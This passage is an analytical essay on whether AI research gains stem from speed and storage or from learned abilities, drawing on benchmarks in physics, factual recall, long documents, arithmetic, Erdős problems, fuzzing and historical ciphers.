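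*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extra speed wouldn't help much with designing tests, since a faster model would only produce more designs that aren't useful.

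### Could speed explain OpenAI's rising success rate?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a second report on its own research, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. It estimates how often agents complete tasks from researchers without human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, the rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours.

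The measure counts completed tasks, so doing the same work faster would not raise it. But a faster agent can make more attempts before a researcher loses patience. If attempts were independent and the agent could recognise a success, about 2.4 times as many attempts would raise the rate from 23 to 46 per cent. Agent runtime at OpenAI increased elevenfold, so there would have been enough runtime for that many attempts.

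This explanation's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. METR ran GPT-5 repeatedly on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Unlimited retries could therefore have raised its success rate from about a half to about two thirds, but not doubled it. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, extra attempts might explain part of the rise but probably not all of it.

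Researchers may instead have changed which tasks they delegated. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. If those rates stayed fixed while monitoring grew from none of the delegated tasks to 39 per cent of them, and the rest were all coding tasks of this kind, overall success would rise from 25 to 46 per cent without any improvement in the agents.

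That is an extreme case, but the mix of tasks did change. OpenAI's September report shows a marked increase in monitoring between January and August. It also describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, which would tend to lower the success rate. Better models, a better choice of tasks and more attempts could all have contributed, and the published rates don't separate their effects. Tirelessness matters most in work like monitoring, so monitoring's high success rate gives some support to the view that AI's advantages come mainly from older abilities.

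### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* makes it easier to separate accuracy from speed. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. Without AI, a typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The AI agents received no hints, could search the web and write programs, and usually had up to eight hours.

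GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, then found mistakes in the experts' solutions. Once the experts corrected these mistakes, Astra's answers proved to be right. The one problem it failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other agents solved it either.

One calculation concerns black holes in a theory with four-dimensional spacetime, and a published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at points where ordinary methods break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. Numerical routines for the last step have existed for decades, and any of the agents could write one. Gemini and GLM failed because they used formulas that hold only in five dimensions, an error that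 a faster processor would not have corrected.

The table shows the results for all five agents with web access. The figure for GLM is based on list prices, although the team paid less through a subscription.

| Agent | Right answers out of 50 | Tokens read and written | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 37 million | $2.33 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 211 million | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 607 million | $1.90 |
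| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 1,026 million | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 972 million | $6.23 |

A large volume of fast work didn't make up for DeepSeek's lack of skill. DeepSeek processed about 27 times as many tokens as Astra and solved 22 fewer problems. Most of those tokens were cached input, because an agent rereads its earlier work at each step, but DeepSeek also wrote 25 times as much as Astra. This doesn't prove that working longer is useless, since the models differ in many other ways and each agent attempted the set only once. A weak agent may also use more tokens because it is stuck.

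Chandra and colleagues judge that the best agents can now calculate as well as world experts do in their own specialties. Astra's advantage over an expert in the relevant specialty is therefore mostly that it solves these problems faster and at lower cost. It wrote an average of about 18,000 tokens per problem, which would take five minutes at 60 tokens a second, plus the time its programs took to run. A day of the expert's time would cost $400 at the $50 an hour assumed earlier, more than 170 times Astra's average cost.

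Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. A physicist working outside their specialty would need extra time to learn a new field, so much of Astra's lead over that person is in knowledge and skill. An older algebra program could do many of the individual steps, but it couldn't interpret the question or choose the steps.

### Where speed brings little

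Speeding up part of a project saves at most the time that part used to take. If agents do 40 per cent of the work a hundred times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project takes 60.4 per cent of its original time. Even with infinitely fast agents, it would take 60 per cent. A medical trial that follows patients for a year still takes at least a year, however quickly a model analyses the results.

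Waiting for approval has the same effect. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the repair into use. If the engineer replies the next morning, the repair goes into use at about the same time whether it took four minutes or four hours. Long tasks also often need human help. In the six months before OpenAI published its September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

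In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks hide how often agents need this help. A projection from benchmark scores suggests that the best models of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent success. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the task length supported by OpenAI's data on real work, which implies a length of about 12 minutes. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation that METR did not measure. But needing help every so often still limits an agent to the pace of whoever provides it.

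AI research may have fewer such delays than medicine, because its experiments run on computers. METR also assessed progress at Anthropic and found that scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from going further. However, METR's assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI expects computing power and the tasks hardest to automate to become more important limits as agents speed up other work.

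Checking answers is often the slowest remaining step, and it changes which agent is the best value. DeepSeek was the cheapest agent in the physics test, at 75 cents a problem, but almost half its answers were wrong. If a physicist paid $50 an hour spends an hour checking each answer, a correct answer costs about $94 from DeepSeek and about $53 from Astra. Astra's greater accuracy saves more of the physicist's time than a faster version of DeepSeek could.

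## Memory, knowledge and exact calculation

People rely on a pocket calculator's answers without checking them, but a language model can get a multiplication wrong, even though it runs on chips that do trillions of arithmetic operations a second with hardly any faults. The chips use this arithmetic to predict the next token, and the predicted number can be wrong even when they carry out every step correctly.

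A disk can keep a perfect copy of a book, but a model trained on the book usually can't recite it. Of the kinds of memory an agent can use, only files and databases work the way computer storage did before 2022.

| Store | What it contains | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Files and databases | Text and records that someone saved, which an agent reaches with a tool | Returns exactly what someone saved, or nothing |
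| Weights | What the model learned in training | Compressed, and can produce a wrong answer that looks like a right one |
| Context window | The current request, any documents supplied with it, and the model's own earlier output | Holds the exact text, but the model may overlook or misread parts of it |

### How much the weights can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a model's weights can store by training small models on random strings. A random string has no patterns to learn, so a model can get better at predicting it only by memorising it. For example, a string of 64 symbols, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, takes 11 bits per symbol to write down, or 704 bits in all. If somebody with a copy of the trained model needs only 104 bits to reconstruct the string, the model has memorised the other 600. Morris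 and colleagues added up the memorised bits for larger and larger datasets until the total stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the space a model takes up on a disk is no use for memorising.

At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, which is less than a DVD holds. Meta trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, that is roughly 60 terabytes of text, 17,000 times the model's capacity. Even if the model compressed text to a tenth of its size, it could keep less than a thousandth of what it was trained on. These figures are rough, partly because the models whose capacities Morris and colleagues list have at most 7 million weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026)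 also cites a lower estimate of 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained with invented facts.

Genewein and colleagues list being able to memorise large parts of the internet as one of the advantages of digital intelligence. On these estimates, an 8-billion-weight model can store only a tiny part of its training text word for word. A model with a trillion weights could store 450 gigabytes, still under one per cent of 60 terabytes.

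Limited space may even encourage models to generalise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data than that, they retained less about particular passages and relied more on patterns that many passages share. A model that has learned the pattern of addition can answer a sum that never appeared in its training text, whereas a disk can only return the sums stored on it.

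Each fact that follows no pattern still takes up its own space in a language model. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need a trillion weights and 100 passes through the data to memorise everything in Wikidata, a free database of facts. An ordinary disk can store Wikidata in one pass.

Park (2026), in *Position*, compares a model's weights to human habits, which form gradually through repetition, unlike memories of events, which can form after a single experience. This seems right about training, where one example barely changes the weights. A model can use a new fact immediately if it is in the context window, but won't have it in the next conversation unless a program saves it to a file. Park also argues that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning can't arise without a built-in memory for events. That is hard to reconcile with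 the 49 physics calculations that GPT-6 Astra got right using only weights, a context window and ordinary tools.

### Guessing where a database would return nothing

A database returns nothing when it lacks a record, but a language model always has a most likely next token, so it can produce a fluent answer whether or not it ever learned the fact. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how often models answer without knowing the fact. It includes questions in business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The rate leaves out some guessing because a lucky guess counts as a correct answer.

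In autumn 2026 the rates for leading models ranged from 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to 59 per cent. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The table adds figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The approximate numbers are calculated from the benchmark's net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

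| Model | Right answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | About 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 11% | About 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | About 57% | About 12% |

Fable has the most knowledge of the four models and the highest hallucination rate. On 100 of these questions, it would give 31 more right answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones.

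A model's tendency to guess can change a lot while its knowledge changes little. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 per cent at high effort and 4 per cent at medium effort, although the weights are presumably the same. Telling what one knows from what one doesn't seems to be a separate skill, which databases don't need and models acquire to very different degrees.

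Models' recall has improved quickly. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced its benchmark, the highest accuracy was 39 per cent, shared by Grok 4 and GPT-5. A year later Fable reached 79 per cent, even though questions that had become too easy had been removed. Bigger disks can't explain the improvement, because disks had been large enough to hold all of these facts for decades.

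### Long documents

A model has access to the exact text of anything in its context window. GPT-6 Astra's window holds a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. At each step, though, the network compares a list of numbers for the current position with lists for earlier tokens, and takes most of its information from the closest matches. Training determines what counts as a match, so a sentence on page 900 can be in the window word for word and still have almost no effect on the answer.

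Mai and Attia (2025) note in *HELM Long Context* that earlier models with long context windows failed at tasks as simple as finding one planted fact in a long text. Recent tests are much more demanding. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the company Surge AI, uses 100 professional documents totalling 4,592 pages. A model has to combine evidence from text, tables, charts, footnotes and exclusions, and it passes a task only if its response meets every criterion that experts set. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra ranked first, passing 33.2 per cent of tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 ranked third, passing 26.2 per cent.

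The documents average 46 pages, a small fraction of what fits in the context window, so running out of space can't explain most of the failures. The pass mark is also strict. There are 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per document. If each document had one task and the criteria were independent, a model that met each criterion 92 per cent of the time would meet all 13, and so pass, on only about a third of the tasks. Some failures probably come from misreading charts, which has little to do with memory. Still, the search box in a PDF reader reliably finds every occurrence of a word, though it can't detect that a footnote on page 40 cancels a figure on page 3.

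### Piffer's argument from working memory

Mathematics may be where a large, exact workspace helps most. Piffer (2026), in *AI Isn’t Outthinking Mathematicians. It’s Out-Remembering Them*, argues that some of what looks like superior reasoning comes from escaping the limits of human working memory, the small amount of information that a person can hold in mind and manipulate at once. Multiplying two three-digit numbers in your head is hard mainly because you have to remember partial results while you calculate others. Experts cope by "chunking", or treating a familiar group of symbols as one item, but they can still hold only so much. A model can keep the problem, hundreds of equations and several abandoned approaches in its context window.

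Piffer supports this with research on children. Alloway and Alloway (2010) tested working memory at age five and school attainment six years later. Working memory predicted numeracy and literacy better than IQ did, and still predicted them when they controlled for IQ. Blankenship and colleagues (2015) found that, among children of the same age and similar IQ, those with better working memory tended to do better at calculation. Friso-van den Bos and colleagues (2013) pooled many studies of primary school children and found the same link, though its strength depended on the tasks. Piffer accepts that working memory and intelligence overlap and that statistics can't fully separate them.

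These studies show that working memory limits people who have to calculate in their heads. But mathematicians have had paper for centuries and searchable files for decades, and a cheap laptop stores far more than a million tokens. The model has no advantage in *capacity* over a person with these tools.

A language model keeps an advantage in how quickly it can read a text and draw on any part of it. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take someone reading 240 words a minute 52 hours to read once. A model that reads 10,000 tokens a second needs less than two minutes, and can then use any part of the text each time it writes a token. A mathematician with 1,500 pages of notes might never notice that a lemma on page 200 settles the case on page 1,400. This advantage is the strongest part of Piffer's case. Ordinary search software only partly makes up for it, because the mathematician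 has to know what to search for.

But a large context window doesn't determine what a model should do next. Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a window of up to a million tokens, in February 2024. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon have windows no bigger than that, yet they are far better at mathematics. Piffer could reply that the models of early 2024 wrote little reasoning in their windows, while later ones fill them with it. That is true and probably explains much of the improvement, but developers had to train models to do this. Models had to learn what to write down, when to drop an approach and which earlier result to go back to. Without that ability, a model leaves the extra space unused or fills it with mistakes.

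Piffer also notes that people are much better than models at silently thinking of a number, changing it and keeping the new value in mind. Models generally have to write intermediate results down.

### How a network does a sum

A model that answers "226 − 68 =" immediately has nowhere to write intermediate results, so it has to get the answer from a single pass through the network. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced how four language models do this. To find which components mattered, they ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's activity with its activity from a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed.

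The calculation goes roughly like this:

1. The network converts each number and symbol into a long list of numbers.
2. A few components copy information about 226, the minus sign and 68 to the position of the equals sign.
3. In the middle and later layers, individual units respond to particular patterns in the sum. Each one slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern.
4. The answer with the highest total score comes out as the next token.

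One unit that Nikankin and colleagues found responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. The other three rules in the table are invented but similar. Each rule gives one point to every answer that fits it.

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The result is even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
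| The result is between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The correct answer, 158, scores highest by one point. If the last rule failed, 158 and 168 would tie. The real network has many more rules, since about 200 units in each layer matter for a given operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important units to a recognisable rule. They conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

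Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a tidier scheme in three similar models. Each model represents a number partly by its size and partly by its position on four dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The model stores a number *a* as *a* itself together with cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), where *T* is the number of steps each dial takes to go round.

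The network in effect adds 47 and 38 by turning the dials. Each step on the ten-step dial is 36 degrees, so 47 points to 7, at 252 degrees, and 38 points to 8, at 288 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which points to 5, so the answer ends in 5. The two-step dial indicates that the answer is odd, and the 100-step dial and the size component place it near 85.

The two accounts may describe much the same thing, because a unit that favours answers ending in 8 could be reading the ten-step dial. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the dials explain some other operations less well, including division by 5, so models may use different methods for different operations. In both accounts, the models learned their method by predicting text. That method is separate from the chip's own circuits for adding numbers, and it is less reliable. On the 10,000 possible sums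 of two numbers below 100, the three models scored 77.2, 80.5 and 98.0 per cent. These are small models, the newest from 2024, and current ones may calculate differently.

### Longer numbers and calculators

Both teams used numbers short enough to be single tokens. A long number takes several tokens, and the model has to produce the answer piece by piece while keeping track of the digits it carries. In 2023 Dziri and colleagues reported that GPT-4 got only 59 per cent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right.

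Models that write out their reasoning can do much longer calculations, because they can put partial results in the context window and check them, but small errors build up. Multiplying two numbers of *n* digits by the school method takes about *n*² single-digit products. If a model got each product right 99.9 per cent of the time and never corrected a mistake, it would get 99 per cent of three-digit problems right, 67 per cent of 20-digit problems, and about one in 20,000 of the 100-digit problems. For 1,000-digit numbers, the million products alone would fill a million-token window even at one token each. They would cost $50 at GPT-6 Astra's output price, while a cheap phone can do the whole multiplication almost instantly.

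A calculator is also just as accurate on unusual calculations as on common ones. Varoquaux, a machine-learning researcher, describes an example from McCoy and colleagues in which a language model was very good at calculating (9/5)*x* + 32 but not (7/5)*x* + 31. The first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet. The second is no more difficult to calculate, but people rarely have a reason to write it down.

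Access to a calculator or a programming language solves most of this problem. The model writes a short piece of code, such as an instruction to print 226 − 68. An ordinary program runs the code and puts the result, 158, into the context window as text, and the model copies it into its answer. Python, for instance, can calculate exactly with whole numbers of any length that fits in the computer's memory.

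The remaining errors are in setting up the calculation. The model has to choose the right formula, copy the digits correctly and check that the result makes sense. Gemini and GLM failed the black-hole calculation in the physics test because of their formulas, not their arithmetic. A model also has no advantage in exact calculation over a person with the same calculator, except that it can type faster.

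### Whether broad knowledge is an old ability

Whether broad knowledge counts as an old computing ability depends on what someone does with it. Storing it is old, since libraries did that long before computers, and so is searching it for an answer that someone has already written down.

Computers could store knowledge before they could apply it to a question nobody had asked. Any computer could have stored the published paper that the black-hole calculation starts from, but before language models no software could have adapted the paper's equations to a different problem on request.

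Researchers tried to get this kind of competence from an exact store. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common knowledge as formal rules that a program could reason with. People entered millions of statements over several decades, but Cyc never came close to the range of a current language model. It had exact storage, fast processors and a large body of knowledge, but it lacked a general way to apply that knowledge to whatever a user typed. One project isn't enough to show that the approach was hopeless.

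Combining knowledge of many fields in one system also matters. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* gives the example of a conjecture in geometry that was settled using ideas from algebraic number theory. An expert in number theory could probably have applied them but had no reason to try. Universities and libraries also hold knowledge of both subjects, but a language model working on a problem in one can bring up a technique from the other without anyone having to bring experts together.

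### Knowledge in place of intelligence

Some people accept that models apply their knowledge but think it hides a shortage of intelligence. They argue that performance depends on both, and that a large amount of one can make up for too little of the other. They think a model has seen so many worked problems that it knows a procedure for almost everything and rarely has to work anything out from scratch. Granger similarly complains that AI systems master tasks by processing millions of instances.

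The main evidence is how much data the models need. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words, or roughly 290 million tokens. The 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 50,000 times as much. The comparison overstates people's advantage because they also learn from what they see and do, but they still seem to learn a new game or concept from far fewer examples than models do.

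One reply is that the line between knowledge and intelligence isn't clear. Knowing how to break a problem into parts, or when to try a special case, is knowledge of procedures, but it's also a large part of what people mean by intelligence. Varoquaux mentions a 1987 conjecture by Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum that accumulated knowledge lets a system solve new tasks with less learning. If so, a model that knows more should also need fewer examples to learn a new task. Models may also need so much data partly because developers have had little reason to make them learn from less where text or practice games are cheap.

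Unfamiliar tasks are a more direct test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on it and 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. However, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC score came with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to a task. With a standard harness used for every company's models, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

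The 37-point gap means that part of the score came from the software around the model. Even so, memorised answers are unlikely to explain a score of 62.7 per cent on games whose rules a player has to discover. Astra may have learned general ways of exploring a game from a huge number of examples and used them on games it had not seen.

If so, the substitution argument does little to support the older-abilities view. The knowledge it describes is mostly knowledge of how to do things, which models got from training and no earlier computer could use in this way. A skill is still real if it took 50,000 times as many words to acquire. But the need for so much text does suggest that models will be weaker in fields where few people have written down how they do their work.

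## Scanning data: learned models against older software

Search engines could already look through billions of pages in under a second in 2010, so a language model might be expected to add little when the job is to find a paper, a mistake in a program or the key to a cipher. These jobs are therefore well suited to a comparison with older software. If the older program can read the material at least as fast as the model and still does worse, scanning doesn't explain the difference.

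The test requires that someone has run the older program on the material and that the model did not win by using far more computing power, but in some cases neither condition is met.

### Searching by word and by meaning

Keyword search uses an index that lists the documents containing each word, much like the index at the back of a book. The engine fetches the lists for the words in a query and ranks the documents that appear on most of them, giving more weight to rare words. This method finds every document that contains a given word, but it misses relevant documents whose authors used different words from the searcher.

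Suppose someone searches for "sets of whole numbers with no three evenly spaced". Mathematicians call these progression-free sets, so a paper called "Bounds for progression-free sets" shares only the word "sets" with the query. A teachers' guide to marking evenly spaced whole numbers on a line shares four words, so a keyword search ranks it higher.

In search by meaning, a neural network turns each text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, until the two texts in a pair get similar lists and unrelated texts don't. To compare two texts, a computer multiplies the numbers in the same positions in their lists and adds up the results.

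| Text | Words shared with the query | List | Score against the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query | | 0.9, 0.1, 0.4 | |
| Paper on progression-free sets | 1 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.94 |
| Teachers' guide | 4 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.34 |

A computer from 1990 could have done this arithmetic, but it lacked the ability, which comes from training, to produce lists of numbers that reflect meaning.

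Beyond comparing lists, an agent can guess that the field has its own term, search for that term, open the paper and check whether the theorem covers the case in question. François Charton, an engineer at AxiomMath, told Physics World that language models are good at "finding similar instances of a problem, or a proof". A mathematician who already knows the right term can often find the same paper with a keyword search, so the model's advantage is probably greatest for people searching outside their own field.

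### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom hoped modern techniques would resolve many of the obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. Erdős had stated some problems unclearly, so Bloom also had to work out how they should be stated.

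The site listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution. This was weak evidence that no solution existed, because there were so many problems and hardly anyone had looked at some of them for decades.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney entered one of the open problems into ChatGPT. "And then it just told me there was a reference," Sawhney told Scientific American. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

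Sellke announced that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

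Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". That is fair about the mathematics, which wasn't new, but it understates the difficulty of the search. The papers were available to anyone with a search engine, but neither Bloom nor the site's visitors had found them. In a later case, Google's model Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper settled problem 1089, although the paper did not present it as a solution. Searching for the words of Erdős's problem would be unlikely to find such a remark. OpenAI's report, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), lists the work on the ten problems under "Deep literature search".

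As a search result, the episode is evidence for a learned ability, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Nobody gave a librarian or a mathematician the same list of problems and a week with ordinary search tools. Some of the ten solutions may have been overlooked only because nobody had looked very hard.

### How many later solutions were new

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public record of AI contributions to Erdős problems. In the months after the episode, Scientific American drew on that record to report that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October. Most of this help was again literature search. In many other cases, models had pieced together existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, according to a passage of the article reprinted by Human Progress, a model constructed an original proof with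 little human input.

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery* (2026), Google researchers ran Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and resolved 13. For eight of these, Gemini found an existing solution. The other five solutions appeared to be new. The researchers concluded that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source. Any count of new solutions is therefore provisional, since a proof that looks original may later turn up in a forgotten paper. Tao noted that this had happened in most earlier cases. He regarded problem 728, which AI solved "more or less autonomously" in early 2026, as a milestone partly because nobody could find the result in the literature, although people did find similar results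 that used similar methods. Most solutions that AI produced on its own in that period were short and used standard techniques.

Models are less likely to have memorised the answers to later problems. Epoch AI (2026) chose 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, and mathematicians or AI systems have since solved 17 of them. The models that Epoch AI had tested by late October had no training data from after June, so they could not have memorised those solutions. The main idea behind a solution could still have appeared elsewhere in their training data. *FrontierMath Erdős* notes that experts can take considerable time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one.

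In the first months after the episode, AI mostly found existing solutions and rarely produced new ones. AI systems have since proved much harder results, which they could not have found by searching the literature.

### Flaws that random testing had missed

Large programs contain mistakes, some of which are security flaws. Developers have long looked for them by fuzzing, which is automated random testing. A fuzzer starts with a few ordinary inputs, such as valid video files, and changes them at random. It runs the program on each altered file and checks for crashes. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the program each file reaches. If a file reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further, so the tests gradually reach deeper into the program.

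Fuzzing relies almost entirely on speed and endurance, and it has found a great many flaws. But suppose a mistake shows up only when an eight-byte number in the file has one particular value. A random number would match it about once in 18 quintillion tries, so a fuzzer running 10,000 tests a second would need about 58 million years on average. A programmer reading the code might spot the value at once. Modern fuzzers have techniques for conditions as simple as this one, but they still struggle when a mistake depends on how several distant parts of a program interact.

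In April 2026, Anthropic described a flaw of this kind in its account of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The flaw had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a free program that many applications use to play and convert video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without exposing the flaw. The line went wrong only if a single frame of video consisted of tens of thousands of pieces, far more than normal. A counter then reached a number that the program also used to mark "empty". FFmpeg's developers have since fixed the flaw.

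The older software had run this line far more often than the model could have read it. The model did better because it could work out what the code did and notice that one number had two meanings. Endurance also mattered, since Anthropic ran the model on FFmpeg's code several hundred times. A human expert could also have found the flaw by reading the code, but none had in 16 years.

In 2024 Google's agent Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a very widely used database program. Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, the older method, and failed after 150 hours of processor time. SQLite's developers already relied heavily on fuzzing, but the usual set-up did not switch on the component that contained the flaw. Running that set-up faster would not have found the flaw, although a person could have changed the setting.

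Fuzzers still have one clear strength: a crash proves something is wrong, whereas a model reading code can report flaws that don't exist. Agents therefore often use the model's learned ability to find a suspected flaw, then test it by running the program, which computers could already do before 2022.

### What code-breaking programs had lacked

The cipher solvers that computers have run for decades often needed a person's help. Hiru News describes how researchers used such software on a letter from the Thirty Years' War, whose writer, von Wandersleben, used up to eight different signs for E. Waldispühl, one of the researchers, had to judge the partial solutions using knowledge of old German, and called the work "very much back and forth between the machine and the human validator".

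A solver also needs a transcription, and old handwriting is hard to read. At Notre Dame in Paris, historians trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records. The system recognises 88 to 94 per cent of characters, according to the Straits Times. At 90 per cent, a transcription of the roughly 1,300 marks in the letter to Marmont would contain about 130 errors, any of which could mislead a solver that did not allow for errors.

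Different specialists normally do the transcribing and the code-breaking, as The News International notes in its account of the Marmont letter, but GPT-6 Astra did both. DeepTech's *尘封217年的拿破仑密信，被GPT-6 Astra用6小时解开* (2026) adds that Astra compared the result with historical records. On 16 March 1809, Napoleon had ordered the positions of the main French and allied forces to be sent to Marmont in cipher. Church used the troop numbers, commanders' titles and positions in the decoded text to date the letter to late March 1809, whereas Tomokiyo's list had dated it to 1807.

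A team of specialists could have done all of this with the old software. The model's main advantage over such a team was that it let one engineer complete every step in an evening of machine time. Unlike the old software, the model could also do the reading and the historical work.

A German radio message from November 1918 needed even less that was new. The sender had used the ADFGVX cipher, which works in two stages:

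1. A grid of letters and digits turns each character of the message into a pair drawn from the letters A, D, F, G, V and X.
2. The sender writes these letters in rows under a keyword, then reads them off column by column, taking the columns in the alphabetical order of the keyword's letters.

Historians had a list of keywords that the German army used, and the code-breaker George Lasry and others had already decoded hundreds of messages. *GPT-6 Astra Solves a WWI German Radio Cipher* (prinz, 2026) reports that Astra solved one of the remaining messages with the known keyword TRUPPENVERSCHIEBUNG ("troop movement"). According to the records, the army introduced that keyword on 9 December, but the sender had already used it on 27 November. The message's 170 letters decode to 85 characters about an English cruiser arriving at Sevastopol and an allied squadron following on the 26th. Astra then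 found the log of HMS Canterbury, which records both arrivals.

An ordinary computer could have tried every known keyword on every unsolved message in moments. According to Astra, nobody had solved this one because of a mismatch in dates, which would have led people to rule the keyword out. If that is right, the older software could have solved it if someone had run it without that restriction. The case therefore fails the first condition of the test. It shows that a model can think of a quick search that people had overlooked, but not that a model can break ciphers that older software can't.

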